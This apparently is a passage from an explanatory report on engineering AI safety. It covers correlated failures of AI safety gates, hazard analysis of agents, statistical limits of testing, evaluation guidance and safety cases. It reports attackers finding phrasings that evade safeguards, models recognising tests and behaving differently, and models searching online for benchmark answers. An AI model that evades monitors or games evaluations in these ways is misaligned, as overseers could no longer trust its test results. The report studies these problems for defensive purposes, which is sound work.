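Most of the total comes from the shared cause, so reducing shared failures can help more than adding another safeguard. A third safeguard with the same miss rate and the same shared weakness would lower the total only to 0.20%, compared with 0.0008% if all three were independent. Halving the beta factor of the original two would lower it to 0.14%.

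### Why AI safeguards can fail on the same cases

For two safeguards built on related models, 0.1 may be far too low. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper suggests this is because the models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, developers fine-tune them in similar ways, and most share the same basic architecture.

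Using another company's model as the monitor therefore helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

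Exam questions and forecasts are very different from safeguards, but Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured safeguards directly. The safeguards were gates that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that a gate should block. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. Yang also paired one of the judges with a set of fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than the judge did, yet the pair missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

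Fitting the beta formula to the two judges gives a beta factor of about 0.46. If two safeguards each missed 2% of cases and their failures overlapped as much as the judges' did, both would fail in about 0.93% of cases, which is 23 times the 0.04% expected if they failed independently.

Yang could not establish why the judges' errors overlapped. Some actions are hard to judge, and this accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on the method of calculation. The cause doesn't change the joint miss rate, but it does affect the remedy, because swapping in another model won't help with a case that is hard for all of them. Fixed rules have a different weakness, which is that an attacker who knew them could word an action so that none of them matched. Nobody tried to evade the gates in this test. On one set of unfamiliar actions, the rules missed 52.9% even without an attacker.

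Shared instructions can cause shared failures too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson, two software safety researchers, had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeats the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Across a million test inputs, the 48 programs had 429 coincident failures, where independence would give about 115. Many came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Similarly, two safeguards that follow the same written policy on dangerous content could inherit its gaps, even if unrelated companies built them.

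Redundancy still helped in that experiment. When Ron and colleagues took the majority vote of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Developers therefore have good reason to keep several safeguards, but should measure how often the safeguards fail together instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

The same concern applies to techniques meant to make models behave well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven of these techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's abilities. It tentatively concludes that many of the techniques share failure conditions, though some overlap less than others. The comparison is theoretical, so it gives no beta factor.

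### Looking for unsafe commands

The methods above mostly look for things that fail. Leveson objects that this is too narrow for systems full of software. In a presentation published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, she pointed out that the standard tools are 40 to 65 years old and rest on the assumption that component failures cause accidents. Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps:

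1. Decide which losses matter, such as deaths or leaked medical records, which hazards could lead to them, and where the system ends.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a person, a team or a program.
3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Perhaps nobody gives it when it is needed, or somebody gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
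4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example because the controller has a false belief about the state of the system.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose landing legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, so the computer switches off the thrusters and the craft falls to the ground. No part has to break. An engineer could draw a fault tree for this accident, but would first have to think of the vibration. With STPA, the engineer lists the command to switch off the thrusters, sees that it is unsafe in the air, and then looks for reasons the computer might give it before landing.

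STPA produces a list of unsafe commands and the requirements that would prevent them. It doesn't produce probabilities, so it can't show whether a risk is below a limit. If the analysts forget to draw a controller in the diagram, it also won't appear in the results.

The evidence that the method works in practice is encouraging but thin. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months on the reliability of a service, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for a small effort, though the cause of an incident is easier to recognise after it has happened.

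### Attempts on AI systems

Researchers have now tried both STPA and PRA on AI. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, revealing the reason. No attacker is involved. Each tool works correctly, so each would have passed a test on its own.

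Doshi and colleagues started with the loss of privacy as a harm to prevent, and worked out a rule that no email may contain details its recipient has no right to see. They want software outside the model to enforce this rule, so that safety does not depend on the model's judgement. They tested the approach on a formal model of the agent, where a checking program quickly found leaks when there were no such rules, but found none within the range it could search when the rules were included. They had not yet built the rules into a working agent.

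*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses language models to analyse hazards. The hazards included an unlogged model call, two documents attributed to different versions of the model, and a report emailed with unresolved errors. These arise in the software and procedures around the model, so a test of the model's abilities would not reveal them.

PRA requires more adaptation, because a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares the task to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. The paper's version of PRA starts instead from aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge, what it can access and which areas of life it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these to possible harms, and backward from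 those harms. They then rate each harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands and record their assumptions.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, summarise how the approach estimates likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Each probability is conditional on the previous step, so this multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The numbers are hard to find, especially the second.

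An overlapping team went further in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) by building quantitative models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of completing every step, and the damage when they succeed. The team first estimated these figures for attackers without AI. They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one kind of attack, and the team also used language models as stand-ins for experts to produce estimates on a larger scale.

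In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the estimated risk, and all four factors contributed. A hacking test alone gives little information about three of them. It can show that a model completes a step of an attack, but not how many more people would attempt one or how much damage they would do. The team advised against using its exact figures for decisions, because AI risk modelling is still new and the team's method has limitations. In a separate comparison, the language models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers than the human experts did.

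Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found that most current models of AI risk treat their parameters as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. If the same improvement makes several steps of an attack easier, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that the whole attack succeeds, which is the two-safeguards problem from the attacker's side. Modelling the connections is laborious, since even ten parameters form 45 pairs. Nobody can check the results against real cases either, because the catastrophes these risk models are meant to predict have not happened.

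### Model, product or organisation

Before using any of these methods, engineers have to decide what counts as part of the system. The fault tree for the chatbot included theft only because it covered the computers that store the model as well as the model itself.

Bloomfield and Rushby ask AI developers, "What is the system?" They think safety can be discussed sensibly only in relation to an environment, because that is where the harm occurs. The FAA accordingly certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a common cause of failure in complex systems is defining the system as the equipment alone, without the people who use it. For an AI service, they would also include the way updates reach customers. They cite CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed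 computers around the world in 2024.

| Boundary | What falls inside it | A hazard that comes into view |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network and its abilities | The model can help a novice create a known biological threat |
| Product | Safeguards, tools and users | An agent emails private details to colleagues |
| Organisation | Staff, stored copies, updates and internal use | Staff are too slow to shut down an agent |

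McDermid and colleagues call work on a model's general abilities upstream safety, and work on a finished product in its place of use downstream safety. They illustrate downstream safety with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach. The robot is the same in both places, so testing it in isolation would not show which protection it needs.

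By this reasoning, the capability thresholds in developers' frameworks don't describe hazards, because an ability such as acting autonomously could help someone search for signs of cancer or launch an attack. McDermid and colleagues still see a use for traditional safety concepts upstream of hazards. They suggest treating a model's ability to speed up AI research as a possible common cause, because it could bring about the other dangerous abilities sooner, and they propose using common-mode analysis to assess the strength of AI guardrails.

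Mylius drew the widest boundary, around an imagined AI company whose staff use an agent of uncertain trustworthiness for their own research. The analysis treats teams and individual employees as controllers alongside the software, so its list of unsafe actions includes slow shutdown by staff, which an analysis of the model alone could not have included. A company faces such hazards as soon as its employees start using a model, which may be long before release. OpenAI recognised this when it required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider internal use.

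### Can anyone list the hazards of a general-purpose model?

Critics of hazard analysis for frontier models say that the list of hazards would never end. Jackson and colleagues argue that PRA works in nuclear power and aerospace because engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail, but that they cannot do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended environment. Doshi and colleagues chose a calendar agent partly because they think an agent that can do anything is too broad for precise safety requirements. McDermid and colleagues have met a milder version of the problem with electric car motors, which have far fewer possible uses than a frontier model. Some car safety standards allow engineers to analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of them advised on a motor that a manufacturer might fit to each wheel or to an axle, and covering all the arrangements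 was harder than analysing one actual design.

This objection is right about completeness. If the list of scenarios is partial, the total risk calculated from it will tend to be too low. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that many current methods produce only lower bounds of this kind. Before release, a developer needs to show that a risk is below a limit. A lower bound can't establish this, although it can show that a risk is above the limit.

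The objection is less convincing as a reason not to try. A model may have endless uses, but the losses people most want to prevent are far fewer, and STPA starts from those. Developers also know a lot about some of the settings where their models work. When a company runs an agent on its own computers, it knows which files the agent can read, which tools the agent can use and who can stop it. The company can analyse that arrangement, or a product it designs itself, as thoroughly as Doshi and colleagues analysed the calendar.

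A model developer knows much less about what other companies will build with its model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that those companies have to describe the environment and find the hazards themselves. They suggest that model developers ask which general claims about a model would help those companies most. For the model as a whole, they propose a systematic and open assessment of hazards across a wide range of possible applications. They note that international commitments on frontier AI already seem to assume worst cases, much as a reactor's design basis does, but that nobody has explained how those cases were chosen.

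## What a test can show, and how AI testing methods are being standardised

Once engineers have found a hazard and set a limit on how often it may occur, they need evidence that the system stays within that limit. Testing gives the most direct evidence, but a system can pass thousands of tests in a row and still fail more often than the limit allows.

### What follows from a run without failures

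Suppose testers try a safeguard n times and it never fails. Call its true probability of failure on each trial p, and assume that p stays the same and that the trials are independent. The chance of a run without failures is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, the testers would have needed a lot of luck to see no failures. By convention, they rule out every value of p that would have given them less than a 5% chance of that luck. The largest value they can't rule out is the one for which

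(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 trials without failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3%. The 95% means that if the true probability were higher than that, 100 trials would pass without failure less than one time in 20. The safeguard may fail much less often than 3% of the time, or never, but the test hasn't shown this.

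For an aircraft, the same calculation works with flight hours in place of trials. To support a limit of one failure per billion hours, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of flying without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would take about 340,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would take 340 years. If one failure occurred, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. A test that somebody could actually run, such as a year of continuous flying without failure, supports a limit of only about one failure in 2,900 hours.

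Two papers from 1993 explained what this means for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods would require an impractical amount of testing. They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modelling, measures how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults and extrapolates the trend, but it still requires too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities. This works only if the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli doubted and which Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programmers had already contradicted.

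In the other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered a wider range of evidence: testing, growth models, calculations from a system's structure, and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these raises the reliability that engineers can justify, but not enough. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they recalled that they had started from requirements for failure probabilities below one in a billion per hour.

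A calculation shows why a test adds so little to what people already believe. Suppose someone starts out regarding every failure rate as equally plausible, then watches a system run for 1,000 hours without failing. They should put the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing at only 50%. Anyone who is confident after such a test that the system will run for a billion hours without failing must have been almost as confident before it.

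### Evidence from how developers made the software

In aviation, much of that confidence comes from how developers write and check the software, which is why DO-178C consists of development objectives. The standard offers no guidance on predicting reliability from measurements taken during development, for the stated reason, recorded in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". A company that meets all the Level A objectives has therefore not calculated that its software will fail less than once in a billion hours. The industrial standard IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly at its highest level, but it also contains a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

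Engineers have little evidence of how much each objective contributes to safety. *Software Reliability and Dependability*, a later research agenda by Littlewood and Strigini, called for more rigour in using evidence about process. Regulators have long known about the gap. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler, cites an admission from Britain's aviation authority that it could not fully verify that the Airbus A320's software was free of errors. The best argument for the approach is the accident record, in which Bloomfield and Rushby trace no modern crash to failed verification. But that record also reflects pilot training, backup systems and much else, so it is better evidence for the practice as a whole than for any single objective.

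AI developers can't copy Level A directly. One of its objectives is to trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and a trained network has no line of code for refusing to help with weapons. A developer could instead keep records of its training data and show, for example, that it had removed papers on dangerous pathogens. A low score on a virology test would then be more credible, because there would be a reason to expect it. A developer could also show that its training method had produced well-behaved models several times before, although this is weak evidence if each new model is larger and trained differently.

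The aviation approach applies best to the ordinary software around the model. A program that decides whether an agent may send an email, like the rules Doshi and colleagues proposed, can be short enough for engineers to specify, trace and review line by line. For the model itself, no training practice has a long record linking it to a low failure rate, so AI developers have to rely more heavily on tests than aircraft manufacturers do.

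### Where the bound stops working for AI

AI models can be tested much faster than aircraft because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each trial cost one cent, three billion trials would cost $30 million, which a leading developer could afford. Grading the answers would be harder. If an automatic grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, staff would have about three million false alarms to read.

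A more realistic test might consist of 10,000 trials of a safeguard. If none fails, the failure probability is below about 0.03%, which still allows up to 300,000 failures in a billion uses. That figure assumes the uses are like the trials. If every trial was a dangerous request but only one in 10,000 real uses is, a billion uses contain 100,000 dangerous requests, and the bound allows up to 30 failures. A developer that quotes a bound should therefore state what counted as a trial.

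Running more trials doesn't help if the assumptions behind the bound are false. One assumption is that test requests and real requests come from the same mix, but attackers choose theirs. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a safeguard. Testers who try 10,000 phrasings at random have a 1% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who automates a million attempts has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the phrasing and post it online for others to use. This is why developers hire specialists to search for attacks, as OpenAI did with Astra. An unsuccessful search is useful evidence, but its strength depends on the searchers' skill and time, and it doesn't give a failure rate.

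Even without attackers, the tests may not resemble real use. Suppose all 10,000 trials were in English, but 5% of real requests are in other languages and the safeguard fails on 2% of those. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.1%, more than three times the bound. The trials may also be less independent than they look. If a program produced the 10,000 requests by rewording 100 originals, they might give little more information than 100 trials, and the bound would be close to 3%.

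The most unusual problem is that a model may recognise the test and behave differently. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science listed this in *Best Practice* as a common issue that evaluators are likely to face. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test, and the Network asks evaluators to report such remarks alongside the results. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, and the Network describes measuring this as an open line of research.

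Recognition weakens the bound in a simple way. Let a be the share of trials that the model recognises, and suppose it never fails in those. Only the other trials carry any information, so

p ≈ 3/((1 − a)n)

If the model recognises 90% of the trials as tests, 10,000 clean trials count as only 1,000, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials gives any bound. Evaluators can't make this correction because they don't know what fraction of trials the model recognises. They can try to reduce that fraction by making tests more like real use, and they can compare how the model behaves with and without the cues that reveal a test.

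### The guidance that exists

The most detailed public guidance covers the simplest kind of test, in which a computer puts a fixed set of questions to a model and grades the answers. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of voluntary guidance on such tests, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, but the document still appears to be a draft. The Network still cited the January text in July, and NIST's list of its AI centre's releases showed no final version in late November.

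NIST did publish a companion document in February. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) explains how to calculate the uncertainty of a benchmark score.

The Network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated tests, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network's July guide, its first according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), builds on the NIST draft and addresses outside evaluators in particular.

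European rules are more demanding but less detailed. The Network points out that Appendix 3 in the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories' evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means a score reflects what the evaluator set out to test rather than, for example, a bug in the grading program. External validity means the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility means somebody else can repeat the evaluation and get much the same result. If a model recognises that it is being tested, the test lacks external validity, however carefully the evaluator ran it.

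NIST has also tried to cover AI systems where they are used. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) introduces a draft, NIST AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). An organisation starts from its objectives, works out what to measure, runs the tests and interprets the evidence. The trade site Corporate Compliance Insights notes that the aim is to learn what the organisation needs to know about a system in its intended use, so there is no general "pass". That flexibility suits a hospital or a bank, but it's less useful to anyone who wants to compare two developers, because each could design a different assessment.

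The US government has another set of tests that outsiders can't examine. On 3 August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models but did not disclose the document or its metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Outside evaluators can't find errors in a method they haven't seen, though some secrecy can be justified because a developer could train a model on published questions.

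### One evaluation from objective to report

To see how the Network's guide works in practice, suppose an outside evaluator uses it to repeat OpenAI's virology test on GPT-6 Astra.

The evaluator first writes down the objective, because it affects every later choice. Here the objective is to judge whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. Written questions can't measure that, so the evaluator also has to define the construct, the specific ability that the test measures. In this case it is the ability to troubleshoot virology experiments.

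The evaluator then considers construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it is supposed to. A model might do well on the 322 questions because it understands laboratory work, because it is good at multiple-choice exams, or because the questions were in its training data. Even a model that understands laboratory work might not help a novice who can't hold a pipette steadily. The Network asks evaluators to inspect the questions, explain how the test relates to the objective, and draw on threat models and expert knowledge when the relation is indirect. Evaluators can also use statistics to check validity. Scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less well with those from tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

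Keeping the questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has seen them. NIST began a voluntary programme in summer 2026 that tests models on data hidden from their developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with only a few datasets and that NIST has warned against reading too much into early results.

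The evaluator next sets the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. It covers how to word the prompts, how many times to ask each question, which tools the model may use, and whether its safeguards are on. With safeguards on, Astra may refuse to answer, and a low score would then show that the safeguards work but not that the model lacks the knowledge. The Network also suggests switching off internet access where the test doesn't need it, because some models have searched for benchmark answers online.

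During elicitation, the evaluator looks for the prompts and settings that bring out the model's best performance. The score will understate what the model can do if the evaluator makes too little effort, but it may be too high if the evaluator tunes the prompt on the same questions used for the final score. The Network calls such tuning one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. The evaluator could use 5 of the 322 questions for first experiments, 237 for tuning and 80 for the final score.

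The evaluator starts with small trial runs to catch bugs, then does the full run and keeps complete logs. The logs should include the model version, all the settings and the company hosting the model, because the same model can perform worse on a badly configured service. To detect this, the Network suggests checking that results from the first small set of questions roughly match the developer's published scores. Five questions are too few for that, because a model whose true score had fallen from 80% to 60% would still get at least four right about a third of the time.

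A program can score the virology test. Evaluators often use another language model to judge open-ended answers, and the Network wants them to compare a sample of that model's scores with human judgements. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know.

How the evaluator combines repeated attempts also changes what the test measures. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. It has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five. The first figure matters if an attacker can keep trying, and the second matters if a company wants to leave an agent unsupervised. A report that gives only the 70% average leaves out both figures.

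### How certain is a score of 56%?

The evaluator's report should state how uncertain the result is, which depends on what the score is meant to measure. Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, the model's performance on the questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions the test could have contained. Astra scored about 56% on the 322 virology questions. As a measure of benchmark accuracy, that figure is uncertain only because the model may answer differently next time. As a measure of generalised accuracy, it is also uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

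Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, the usual formula gives a 95% margin for generalised accuracy of

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 322) ≈ 5.4 percentage points

The margin grows to about 11 points if the final score comes from only 80 questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could then truthfully report that its new model beat the old one on a test without having shown that the new model is better at that kind of problem.

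Keller and colleagues recommend an established technique called a generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it treats the odds of a correct answer as depending on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the data:

ln(probability right / probability wrong) = ability − difficulty

This technique requires more assumptions than a simple average, but gives more precise estimates when those assumptions hold. Keller and colleagues tried it on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An evaluator who relied on those ratings to judge how advanced a model was could therefore be badly wrong.

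The technique also shows whether failures are predictable. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They tended to get the same table problems right or wrong each time, so a user can learn to avoid those failures. On the logic problems, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, and a user can't learn to avoid failures of that kind.

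Astra's score is still well above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 31% with either margin. It remains uncertain whether a model that beats most virologists on written questions would help a novice in a laboratory, and more questions of the same kind cannot settle that.

### What the guidance leaves out

The Network deliberately limited its guide to automated tests that already exist, because new outside evaluators will probably start with those. It excludes the interpretation of results and most of the other evidence that OpenAI used to decide whether to release Astra:

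| Outside the guide's scope | Corresponding evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| Tests of agents | The browser attack and Irregular's hacking challenges |
| Tests of safeguards | SecureBio's refusal rates and the attacks by four private firms |
| Propensity tests | The simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks |
| Human uplift studies | Mostly written tests in place of new laboratory studies |
| Interpretation of results | OpenAI's indicative thresholds and its advisory group's recommendation |

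The guide also leaves out the design of new tests, assessments by specialists, and open-world evaluations. The Network points evaluators to other work on several of these subjects and may cover some of them later. NIST has started work on uplift studies. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence, announced a draft on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027.

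Princeton University researchers found important gaps in NIST AI 800-2, even within automated testing. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that benchmarks measure almost only accuracy, although NIST's own risk framework treats reliability as fundamental. Drawing on standards from aviation, nuclear power and other industries, it divides reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are.

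They measured these qualities in 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and the models are now old. Still, a developer can't assume that a more accurate model is more reliable. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one's errors are usually harmless and the other occasionally deletes a customer's database.

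The researchers want evaluators to run each task several times, and used five runs in their own study. Five runs are enough to expose a very inconsistent agent but too few to show that an agent is reliable. After five successes in a row on one task, the exact form of the bound still allows a failure probability as high as 45%. They also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it was right. When they removed questions with known grading errors, nearly every agent appeared better at predicting its own success.

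The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil society groups objected to the draft's guidance on what evaluators should look for. NFHA had tested whether language models steered homebuyers towards different areas according to race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups argued that even a well-run evaluation can miss serious harms if its objectives leave them out. They asked for explicit tests for discrimination and for stricter requirements for uses such as housing, lending and healthcare, a tiered approach that would resemble aviation's software levels.

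The groups also asked NIST to recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose. An aircraft manufacturer whose prototype fails a required test has to fix the problem before it can get a certificate, but an evaluator can follow AI guidance and document a serious problem without anyone having to act on it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) raises the related concern that regulators, insurers and certifiers increasingly use evaluation results. It recommends guidance on evaluations for certification and separate treatment of behavioural safety.

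NIST wrote the draft as guidance on measurement, so it would be unfair to expect it to set risk limits or block releases. This defence is weaker against the criticism about reliability, because an evaluator can measure reliability with the same automated tests.

### Accredited laboratories

In other industries, people who rely on a test result also want to know whether the laboratory is competent. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for laboratory competence. A laboratory that measures how quickly aircraft seat fabric burns, for example, can apply to a national accreditation body, whose assessors check its staff, equipment, methods and impartiality. The laboratory has to validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results, and compare its performance with that of other laboratories, often by testing the same samples. It must also trace its measurements through a chain of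 calibrations to recognised references. Accreditation covers only the kinds of test it lists, so a laboratory accredited to test seat fabric would need separate accreditation to test batteries.

The Network's guide contains several of the same ingredients, including records, uncertainty estimates and checks on the judge. It does not require anyone to verify that an evaluator follows it. A company could read the guide one day and offer evaluations the next. (Accreditation of people who audit AI developers is a separate matter, because an auditor examines the company as well as the model.)

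Evaluators could adopt comparisons between laboratories fairly easily, by having several run the same test on a model whose weights are public and fixed. If their scores differed by more than chance would explain, at least one would have a problem with its prompts, settings or grading. Evaluators could also check their test setup against this model instead of relying on the developer's published scores. They would need a stable judge model to grade the answers too. NFHA found in its housing test that the company behind a judge model may withdraw it, which breaks the evaluation. A replacement may grade the same answers differently.

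Elicitation is harder to reconcile with accreditation. Two competent laboratories that burn the same fabric should get nearly the same result, because the standard procedure leaves little room for ingenuity. In a test of dangerous abilities, the better laboratory may get a higher score because it has found a better way to use the model. Requiring every laboratory to use the same prompts, tools and budget makes their results comparable, but those results may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. If laboratories can choose their own methods instead, the results are more informative about the danger but harder to reproduce.

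The Network would always keep the scoring the same and let the objective determine how far to standardise the rest. An evaluator could report two scores for the same model, one from a fixed procedure and one from an open-ended search, along with the time, money and expertise used in the search. An accreditation body could check the first score much as it checks a burning test. For the second, it would have to judge the searchers' skill, perhaps by giving them a model with a hidden ability known to the assessors and seeing whether they found it.

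## The safety case: arguing from evidence to a decision

Before a test score can justify a release decision, someone has to explain why it means that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra through an internal report and its own advisory group. In British nuclear power and offshore oil, the company must write the explanation as a safety case that satisfies a regulator.

### What goes into a safety case

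Bloomfield and Rushby give a simple example based on the unfounded fear that a civil reactor might explode like a nuclear bomb. The claim is that it can't, and the argument is that the core, by design, does not contain enough fissile material. The evidence might be the design documents and fuel records. The case would also need assumptions, such as that the records are accurate, and a context, such as a particular reactor design and fuel. They think this argument is much stronger than calculating that a meltdown is very unlikely to bring the material together dangerously, because it doesn't depend on a probability estimate.

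In a larger case, the company divides the main claim into sub-claims and supports each with its own argument and evidence. A reviewer who disagrees with the conclusion can then point to the step that fails.

With a checklist, a regulator or standards body decides in advance which tests matter, and the company shows that it passed them. In a safety case, the company also has to justify the choice of tests. If a checklist for an AI model required a score below 31% on a virology test, a company making a safety case would have to explain why a model that scores 30% can't help a novice much, and show that the evaluator's prompts brought out the model's best performance.

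In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist that a safety case must be about outcomes, and that reviewers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. A developer that has followed its own framework must therefore also show that a model below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough. Their sketch of an AI safety case includes the kind of risk limit that developers' frameworks lack. It requires the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to stay below an illustrative 1 in 10 million a year.

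Checklists are easier to enforce and leave less room for persuasion, which is partly why aircraft certification relies heavily on them. Safety cases suit a technology for which nobody yet knows the right list of tests, but reviewers need enough expertise to challenge the company's specialists. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work.

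### Windscale and Piper Alpha

Parliament introduced licensing after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and British nuclear operators have had to justify the safety of their plants to a licensing authority ever since. The company that holds the licence writes the safety case. Colleagues who did not work on the case check it, and a committee with outside members advises on the most important cases. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) then examines samples of the case and can withhold permission to go ahead.

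The offshore oil industry adopted the practice after the explosion of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a loosely fitted metal disc. The night shift did not know this and started the pump when another one failed. Gas leaked and exploded, and the fire spread to pipelines from neighbouring platforms.

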